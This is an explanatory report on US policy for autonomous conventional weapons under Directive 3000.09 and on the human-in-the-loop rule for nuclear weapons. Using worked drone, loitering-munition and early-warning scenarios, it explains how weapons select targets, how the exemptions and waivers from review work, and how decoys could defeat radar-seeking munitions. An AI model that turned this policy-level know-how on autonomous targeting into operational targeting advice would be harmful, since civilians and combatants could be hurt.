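# Autonomous Conventional Weapons and Nuclear AI in US Defence Policy

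## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what counts as nuclear AI

US defence policy permits a conventional (non-nuclear) weapon to select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it, provided that the weapon passes review and allows "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. The policy is stricter for nuclear weapons, requiring a human in the loop for every decision to use them.

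The rule for conventional weapons is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 and the current one in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text had been made public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the latest available.

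The "Secretary of War" is the defence secretary. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A year later, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI). For now, the two terms share one legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide to the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

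### The kill chain

Military planners describe an attack as a chain of steps, called the kill chain. In US doctrine, the steps are usually find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most arguments about autonomy concern which of these steps a person still handles.

In a strike on an enemy tank, for example, a surveillance drone's camera picks up a vehicle under some trees (find). Analysts compare the image with others, conclude that the vehicle is a tank and work out its coordinates (fix). Sensors follow the tank as it moves (track). An officer checks it against the rules of engagement, considers who else is nearby, chooses a weapon and approves the strike (target). A crew fires (engage), and someone studies new images to judge whether the tank needs a second strike (assess).

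Software can help at every one of these steps. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that in the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after anyone fires a weapon. Software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve, but does not fire, is a decision-support system. A weapon that uses software for most of the chain may still not count as autonomous, because the Pentagon's test covers only one part of it.

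### One test: who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Selection is narrower than detection. A program that draws a box round every vehicle in a video feed has detected the vehicles, but selection happens only when a person or program decides to attack one of them.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the warhead in its last seconds, as long as the operator still chooses what to hit. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous because a pilot picks an enemy aircraft before launching, then turns away while the missile guides itself to the target. The informal name for this arrangement is "human in the loop".

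An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. People call this "human out of the loop". If the operator can watch the weapon and stop its attacks, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, or "human on the loop". The directive treats a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, since the machine still selects the targets.

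The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", and the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the newer text omits the word "human". But the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a program that approves another program's targets cannot count as the operator.

### The same drone in each class

Picture an armed drone with a camera, software that recognises tanks, a small warhead and a radio link to an operator several kilometres away.

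If an operator marks a tank on a screen and the drone flies to that tank and hits it, the strike is semi-autonomous. It remains so if the radio link drops on the way, because the operator has already chosen the target. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, worked roughly like this. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets manually, while the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal and detonate on impact without help.

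Now the operator changes a setting so that the drone looks for tanks itself, shows each one on the screen and dives after ten seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. That makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The drone attacks whether the operator agrees with the strike or simply does nothing. Supervision also depends on the radio. If jamming cuts the link, the drone either breaks off its attack or continues with nobody able to stop it, depending on how its developers programmed it.

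Finally, suppose the operator draws a rectangle on a map, launches the drone and turns to other work. The drone searches the rectangle alone and strikes any tank it finds. It is now an autonomous weapon without supervision. The operator has not selected a target by choosing a model of tank and an area, because the directive's glossary requires a specific target group to be a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", does not qualify.

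Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, they may no longer be attacking the group that a person selected. According to the article, such a hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment. That seems right for any drone that cannot tell the formation's tanks from others of the same model, because in practice it would be attacking a type of tank. A drone that had kept each vehicle in view since launch would have a better claim to be semi-autonomous. The directive does not settle how close together the targets in a group must be, or how long an operator's selection remains valid.

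### Settings and orders

The airframe, camera and warhead were the same throughout that example, and real weapons can also be autonomous or semi-autonomous with the same hardware. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that once the Altius identifies a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. The Altius could plausibly work as an autonomous weapon, but its design and standing procedure reportedly make it semi-autonomous.

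A missile's classification can even depend on where, when and at what the crew fires it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when their seeker switches on and searches the area ahead. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's view are those an operator selected. The same missile would be hard to call semi-autonomous if the crew launched it towards a crowded stretch of road in the hope that it would find a suitable target.

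The Pentagon has tried to keep this flexibility from becoming a loophole. When officials decide whether a weapon needs extra approval from the top of the department, they treat one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Commanders must use each weapon as its approval allows, and they must get the extra approval before modifying or using an exempt weapon in a way that would require it. But a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt as long as the Pentagon does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode, even if it has the latent ability to do so. A software update can turn that ability into an intended mode without any change to the hardware.

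Outsiders will struggle to classify a weapon by looking at it. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link to its operator against retreating fighters and supply convoys. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Examining the drone would show what its software could do, but not necessarily whether an operator directed the strikes in Libya.

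The evidence on Russia's V2U drone is also unclear. Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and attack targets with no operator involvement. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest. But it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

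Bondar and Mande accept the Pentagon's test, but their main argument is that people wrongly apply it to the drone or missile that carries out the strike. If a command program fuses sensor data, assigns targets and sends out drones, they argue, the program is selecting the targets, however simple the drones are. They want the directive to cover such software as a weapon in its own right. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military actions.

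### Weapons that already do this

Weapons that pick their own targets are decades old. US warships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, since around 1980. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire without a command from the crew, who may have only seconds to react. In its most automatic setting, Aegis, which connects the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, launches interceptors at whatever meets criteria the crew chose beforehand. The Army's Patriot air-defence batteries can also fire automatically while operators watch and can intervene. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

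In their automatic modes, these systems are operator-supervised autonomous weapons. They defend ships and bases, mostly against missiles and aircraft, with a crew nearby. The directive exempts supervised defences against such attacks on crewed ships and bases from the extra approval by senior officials.

The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is a drone that has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Nobody selects the individual radar for it, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It resembles the drone in the rectangle, except that it attacks radars instead of tanks.

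None of these weapons needs AI in the modern sense, because fixed rules about speed, heading or radio signals are enough. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Pentagon's definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Image-recognising software lets a weapon look for targets, such as trucks, that give off no telltale signal and may resemble civilian objects. The directive excludes mines, even though they attack without an operator. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

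### Three duties in the law of war

The people who authorise, direct or operate any weapon must obey the law of war. Distinction requires them to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to spare civilians as far as they can by checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the harm, and calling off the strike if the facts turn out to be different.

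The drone searching its rectangle shows why autonomy makes each duty harder to meet. Its software has to tell a tank from a bulldozer. If the tank is parked against a block of flats, identifying it correctly does not settle whether the strike is lawful. If a bus pulls up beside the tank a minute before impact, somebody or something has to notice and abort. An operator who launches a search has to weigh all this in advance for every tank the drone might meet, rather than for a single tank at the moment of selecting it on a screen.

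### Platform, munition and warhead

A platform is the aircraft, boat or vehicle that carries a weapon, and a munition is the thing that explodes. Autonomy in one does not imply autonomy in the other. A boat that steers itself across an ocean is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks every target for its missiles, while a piloted fighter can release a munition that selects its own targets. One-way attack drones, which fly to their targets and blow up, are both platform and munition, which is one reason everyday talk about "autonomous drones" often leaves unclear whether the flight or the attack is autonomous.

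A weapon is conventional or nuclear depending on its warhead. Some platforms, such as the B-52 bomber and the F-35A fighter, are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either kind. Software installed on such an aircraft to plan routes or recognise threats on conventional missions may still be aboard when the aircraft is carrying a nuclear weapon.

### What "nuclear AI" can mean

"Nuclear AI" is a loose label for uses with very different stakes. Most are within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures that let a president learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

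Maintenance is among the less risky uses of AI in nuclear forces. If a program wrongly predicts which part of a bomber will fail next, a flight may be cancelled. In communications, software might route messages around damaged links or flag an intruder on a network, and an error could delay an order or a report. Planning is riskier, because software that drafts strike options helps determine which choices a president sees. Early warning is riskier still, because a program that sorts satellite and radar data into real missiles and false alarms could shape what a president believes with only minutes left to act.

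Most people fear a machine that itself orders a nuclear strike, and US policy rules this out. All the other uses are compatible with a human giving the order. The phrase "human in the loop" can mislead because its meaning differs between the two standards. For a conventional weapon, it means that an operator selected the target. In nuclear policy, it concerns a president's decision and the actions around it, and how much of the earlier warning and planning it covers depends on the exact wording of the rule.

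## The Pentagon's position on conventional weapons: appropriate human judgment

Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other. In its primer for Congress, the Congressional Research Service corrects news reports that US policy prohibits such weapons. Its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that requiring human judgment over the use of force does not mean requiring a human in the loop.

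The directive requires developers to design every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has kept that phrase since 2012. Most disputes about the policy concern how much the phrase requires of a commander and who checks that a weapon meets the standard.

### Judgment and control

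The directive does not define "appropriate", and US diplomats have defended the omission as deliberate. Their fullest explanation is in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US white paper for talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. It argues that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon, because computers do some jobs better than people. Its examples are the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defences, which can open fire by themselves. A gunner aiming by hand would be slower and less accurate against an incoming missile, so less human involvement may be more appropriate. The diplomats expected such cases to become more common as the technology improved. The standard can therefore permit less and less human involvement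 without any change to its wording.

The same paper separates judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves its recommended strikes by reflex exercises little or no judgment. A commander who studies the terrain, the civilian traffic and the intelligence before launching a weapon that finds its own targets may exercise a good deal of judgment with no manual control. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

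The diplomats argue that automation can serve human intentions even by taking control away from people. They cite an Air Force system that seizes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The comparison is limited because the pilot clearly wants to avoid the ground, whereas a weapon choosing among vehicles makes a choice that the commander left open.

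American diplomats also place much of the judgment well before an attack. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), a statement to the Geneva talks, the U.S. delegation argued that people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only when it engages a target. The delegation gave this as a reason to prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", the stricter standard that many other states favour.

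On this view, the weapon need not make legal assessments. If a commander confines it to an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole complex is a lawful target, the United States considers its use comparable to shelling the complex with artillery. Alternatively, engineers can build a sensor that responds only to a signal that civilian objects generally do not emit. In a later commentary, the United States (2020) said that autonomy could be used to select specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. In such a case, human judgment covers the place, period and kind of target, but not the particular object that the weapon destroys.

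According to the 2018 paper, people always remain responsible, because a machine is not a moral agent and cannot take responsibility for the result in a commander's place. Commanders must make the legal judgments about distinction and proportionality themselves, however sophisticated the weapon.

### Which weapons need senior review

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons undergo testing and legal review and are subject to the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules. Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before development and three must approve it before fielding. The Pentagon exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review.

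Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no intended autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels are exempt on the same condition. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment.

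The directive does not give reasons for these exemptions, but most of the reasons are easy to infer. An operator has already chosen a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. A crew under missile attack may have no time to choose targets, but can still stop the weapon if it goes wrong. Jamming a radio is unlikely to kill anyone directly.

The exemption for defending drones, which the Pentagon added in 2023, is harder to explain because drones have no one aboard to protect. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships and bases, it also does not require the weapon to be intercepting a sudden or massed attack.

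A military service that wants a weapon makes the initial decision on whether it is exempt from senior review. The service must document that decision before formal development and again before fielding, under purchasing rules that the directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to establish. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch, drawing on comments by the arms control scholar Michael Klare, asked for clarity about who decides. The directive's answer is not reassuring, because the organisation that wants the weapon decides unless someone higher up intervenes.

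### Two approvals and a waiver

The first approval comes before "formal development", which begins at a purchasing stage called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. Engineers can therefore build and test early prototypes without this approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior military officer) must all grant it.

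At this stage the officials are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment when planning and using the weapon in the way that is likely. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or break off or ask an operator for further input. Its design and intended use must account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The officials also check the protections against tampering and cyberattack, the plans for testing, the preliminary legal review and, for weapons with AI, the plans to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

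Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the three officials look for evidence instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and controls that show clearly what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must have completed their review, and somebody must be monitoring changes in the battlefield or the data that could cause failures.

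Fielding means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count. An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

The testing duties also cover weapons exempt from senior review. Developers must look for unanticipated behaviour, test against opponents who adapt, and check after software changes that safety features still work. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which, according to the glossary, does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging a target. There is no figure for an acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

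In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The Department of Defense also allowed such waivers in 2012, but not for the legal review. The 2023 text omits that exception. The omission probably has little effect, because the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. A separate paragraph, outside the waiver, requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The testing duties and the standard of human judgment also fall outside the waiver.

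A waiver removes only the requirement that senior officials confirm everybody else has done their work. Losing that check still matters, because a service is most likely to ask for a waiver and hurry its testing during a war. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers, but the defence act for 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### A radar-hunting munition goes through the procedure

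A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives on it. Suppose the Air Force wants one that homes in on enemy air-defence radars, as Israel's Harpy does. A commander would set an area and a time limit, then launch it without knowing where the radars are.

The Air Force would first have to classify the weapon. Like the Harpy, it is autonomous, because the operator chooses only a type of target. The same hardware could be semi-autonomous and exempt if the Air Force intended to use it only against radars that scouts had already located, and crews launched it so that the seeker would probably pick up nothing else.

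Adding a radio link and a stop button would make the munition operator-supervised, but supervised weapons are exempt only when they defend something, and destroying a radar is not the same as intercepting an attack on a crewed aircraft. However, the Air Force might send the munition ahead of a group of combat drones, with an operator watching, to destroy radars that threaten them. A service could argue that this mission qualifies, because the exemption for defending drones does not require an attack to be under way. Senior officials could reject that interpretation, but only if the question reached them.

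If the munition goes to senior review, the three officials first examine how it distinguishes between transmitters. Airports and weather services use radar too, so engineers need a library of military signals narrow enough to exclude their signals. The weapon must also have a safe way to end its flight if it reaches the time limit without finding a target.

A radar signal doesn't show who is nearby, so the commander has to judge the risk to civilians across the whole search area before launch. The risk might be acceptable over open desert but not over an area full of towns. The Air Force would have to show that its planning tools and training let commanders make this judgment.

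Testers would then try to defeat the munition with tactics an enemy could use, such as switching off a radar during the dive or setting up decoy transmitters, perhaps in a village. If the munition passed, the acquisition chief, the policy chief and the vice chairman would examine the results and the final legal review before approving it for fielding.

If the Air Force added the signal of another military radar to the library a year later, the original approval might still cover it. Adding a camera and a list of trucks to attack would surely make the set of targets substantially different, and so require a new senior review. The word "substantially" leaves a lot of room for interpretation in cases between these two.

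The United States has used weapons of this general kind for decades, and cites the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile as an example. The missile can sense the categories of target it is programmed to find and guide itself to them. US diplomats argue that its sensors and programming carry out the intentions of the people who fired it, so firing one does not delegate a decision to a machine. That argument is persuasive when the target is a signal that only a military radar emits. It is much less persuasive when the weapon has to interpret a camera image, because the people who launched it cannot know beforehand what the software will identify as a truck.

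### The tank formation that scatters

Semi-autonomous weapons do not go through senior review, so the meaning of "specific target group" determines which weapons top officials see. The definition is hard to apply in a case described in Just Security, in which a drone swarm arrives after the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered.

At launch the swarm is semi-autonomous, because the commander has selected one particular formation. But the aircraft sighted that formation 20 minutes earlier, and a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in that time. The formation may have occupied only one or two square kilometres, but its tanks could now be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. That area may also contain tanks of the same model from other units, including some whose crews are trying to surrender.

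The directive's rule on time and area offers some help. If the commander approved an attack on one small patch of ground within the next few minutes, drones that find it empty must break off or ask for new instructions. The commander could avoid this by approving a search of all 300 square kilometres for the next hour, but the drones would then be looking for a type of tank within a zone, which does not count as a target group. Widening the limits to keep the attack going therefore weakens the claim that anyone selected the targets.

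The United States accepted in its 2018 paper that even an attack on an authorised target may count as unintended if the facts change significantly between the authorisation and the strike, for example because the two sides agree a ceasefire. The change is less drastic when tanks scatter, because they are still lawful targets. But the commander approved the strike based on where the tanks were and what surrounded them, and both have changed.

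Drones that lose track of the tanks could arguably still count as semi-autonomous if the brigade has good evidence that no other tanks are within reach. Otherwise, they are selecting their own targets. If the developers intended them to keep searching in that situation, the weapon should have gone to senior review. Developers can avoid the problem by programming the drones to request instructions or abort when they lose track.

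The 2012 directive addressed one version of this problem more explicitly. It required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable, after losing communications, to select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition omits this explicit rule. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous under the general definition, so the rule is still implied, but a programme manager could more easily overlook it.

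Just Security also doubts whether the commander who approved the original strike could be held responsible if the searching swarm broke the law. The US holds that the commander remains accountable. But a commander who approved an attack on one formation could fairly reply that nobody asked them about the tank or bulldozer the drones hit.

### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 Pentagon officials described their policy in terms that do not match the directive. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes an official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. An official also told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike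 targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The statement to NOTUS misdescribes the directive, which does not contain the phrase "in the loop" and sets out a procedure for approving weapons that need no operator after activation. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. That is true under the directive, but by that definition a landmine also has a human in the loop, because a person laid it.

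The official's statement that AI does not select targets describes current practice, and it may well be accurate. Phalanx does not contradict it, because that system relies on fixed rules. But a single set of approvals could change that practice, and the Bloomberg story was about a quiet revision of targeting doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. Legislators and suppliers therefore cannot rely on the statement as a rule.

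### What is public about completed reviews

It is not publicly known whether any weapon has completed senior review. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. When the group and others asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

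Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. It says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

The 2019 statement has two possible explanations. Perhaps nobody was then trying to build a weapon that needed approval, or perhaps the services were designing and classifying weapons to fall within the exemptions, which is legitimate if the classifications are right. Outsiders cannot tell which, because exemption decisions are internal. Congress now receives an annual report on approvals and deployments, so some members may know more.

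### The case for the directive

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, is among its best-informed defenders. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) says it is a myth that the policy requires a human in the loop. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he pointed out that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Requiring an operator to select every target would therefore affect defences that navies have relied on for decades, and crews would have to comply when they have the least time.

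Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues wrote the current version to adapt to new technology. The United States had similarly argued in 2018 that a weapon too indiscriminate to build today might, with better technology, put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives, and that a detailed international standard could then prohibit it. This argument works best against rules about particular technologies. A rule that a person must approve each attack on people would not go out of date in the same way, because it depends on a moral view about who should decide.

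Horowitz is not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to reject a drone that misses its target or turns on their own troops. But they have less incentive to avoid civilian deaths, because the victims are not their own people and such mistakes are easier to miss. Horowitz still sees an opening for Congress to write into law the central role of human decisions about force.

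Bondar and Mande of CSIS accept the directive's test for autonomy but want the directive to cover targeting software. Those who consider the directive a good safeguard have reason to agree, because its rules on testing and accountability do little if software outside those rules chooses the targets.

### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch acknowledged some improvements in the 2023 edition, including the requirement that weapons stay within a geographic area as well as a timeframe. Its main objection is that the directive still does not establish what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who determines it. The Pentagon defends the lack of a definition on grounds of flexibility. The directive is clearer about who decides than Human Rights Watch suggests, because the officials conducting a senior review must verify that the weapon meets the standard. For exempt weapons,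 though, the decision stays within the ordinary purchasing system.

Human Rights Watch also objected to a new definition of "unintended engagement", which the testing rules exist to prevent. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The new one covers force "against" them. The group feared that developers could now ignore cases where a weapon hits its intended target but wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so the most serious cases still count. Smaller amounts of accidental damage may not, and on that point the group's reading seems better than the official's.

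Critics also objected to the removal of several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The text still includes the duty to resist interference by unauthorised parties, so little is lost in practice. But the edit fits the long-standing American resistance to "control" as a standard in international talks.

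Human Rights Watch was also uneasy that the 2012 promise to "ensure" that weapons work as expected had become a promise of "sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is weaker but probably more honest, since no programme of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to fool it. But nobody outside the Pentagon can see how much confidence officials consider sufficient. The change from "shall" to "will" appears harmless. The official attributed it to the department's style guide, which rules out "shall".

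Other objections cannot be resolved within the directive because they concern its scope and basic approach. It applies only to the Department of Defense, not to law enforcement or the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also allows autonomous weapons that target people if they pass senior review or receive a waiver. Human Rights Watch wants these weapons prohibited, so improving the review procedure would not satisfy it.

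### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on about 3 September 2026, and no new version was public by early December. The White House also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year.

The Pentagon could have changed its policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April, but it published both earlier editions of the directive, and the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set dates for choosing the new command's leader, consulting Congress and creating career paths in robotics. The reported milestones do not include a new directive.

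Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what was guiding the rewrite, and had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. The House Armed Services Committee has also approved a bill that would tell the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The president's order could lead to a looser directive or a stricter one. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, and officials could count senior review among them. It also requires that the AI agencies adopt be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

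Applied literally to each flight, that requirement would rule out an AI-guided munition that searches for targets beyond radio range, because nobody could monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could instead apply the requirement to the whole stock of munitions, with engineers studying the results of each mission and fixing the software before the next. The 2023 directive already requires something close to this. Under that reading, a weapon could still choose its own targets without human monitoring.

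## The US position on nuclear weapons: a human in every launch decision

The phrase "in the loop", which does not appear in Directive 3000.09, has been part of US nuclear policy since 2022. But officials have worded the nuclear rule in several ways, and these versions require human involvement at different steps between the first sign of an attack and the launch of a missile.

### From sensor to order

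If Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles at the United States, they would take about 30 minutes to arrive. The other times given here are approximate, because the exact times are secret and would vary from one attack to another.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute, and computers work out where each missile came from and roughly where it is going. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain cannot detect the warheads until they rise above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes into the flight. Officers want evidence from both because satellites detect heat and radars detect radio echoes, so the same error is unlikely to occur in both. The military calls this principle dual phenomenology.

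Existing warning systems are semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators judge whether they are a threat, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* sets out this division in written questions and answers from October 2025, when Correll was the nominee to lead Strategic Command. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, report how confident they are that an attack is real.

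If an attack looks real, the Pentagon's command centre sets up a secure call with the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders. Officers describe the attack and the available strike options. The president can ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement. When the committee asked Correll whether the president should have sole authority to start and end nuclear use, he answered "Yes." The human in the loop for the decision itself is therefore the president, and none of the policy texts adds a second person.

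The call to brief the president might begin eight to ten minutes after the launch. The president would have to give the order by about the 20th minute to fire American land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. That leaves perhaps ten minutes for the briefing and the decision, and some published estimates are as low as six. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave the president no useful time.

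The president gives the order by reading a code from a card to an officer, who checks it. This check confirms the president's identity but does not assess whether the order is wise. The command centre then sends a short encrypted message over separate radio, satellite and land links, telling crews which plan to carry out and when. Missile crews compare the message with codes locked in their safes, and two officers have to turn their keys together. Normally a second crew must do the same before a missile will launch. Land-based missiles can launch within a few minutes of the order, while submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

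### Informing a decision and executing it

Every step before the president's decision informs it, and every step after, from reading the code on the card to turning the keys, carries it out.

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep people involved in both informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in a joint paper two months earlier. In October 2024 the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned the promise into an instruction to government agencies. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, issued a statement on the subject the following month, and in December Congress added a provision to the annual defence act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).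 The Trump administration restated the policy in May 2026, in a report to a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of most of these texts.

| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | Policy of one administration |
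| White House framework, October 2024 | Almost the same words, as a ban on removing the human | Binding on agencies until June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Weapon functions, checks that orders are genuine, and execution of the president's decisions | Statute, but it says only what AI "should not" do |
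| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Declaration to other states |

A hypothetical system shows how much the wording matters. If software replaced the warning officers, it would combine the satellite and radar data, determine whether an attack was under way and send its finding directly to the president. The president would still decide what to do, so this would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement. It would probably also be consistent with section 1638, because Congress asked for "positive human actions" in the execution of the president's decisions and did not mention the information behind them. But it would break the 2022 promise, which covers actions critical to informing the president, because deciding whether an attack is real is one of the most critical.

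The second system keeps the officers but removes the crews. The president gives an order, software passes it on, and the missiles launch automatically. The Biden–Xi statement still permits this, but Section 1638, the 2022 review and the 2026 report are all plainly against it.

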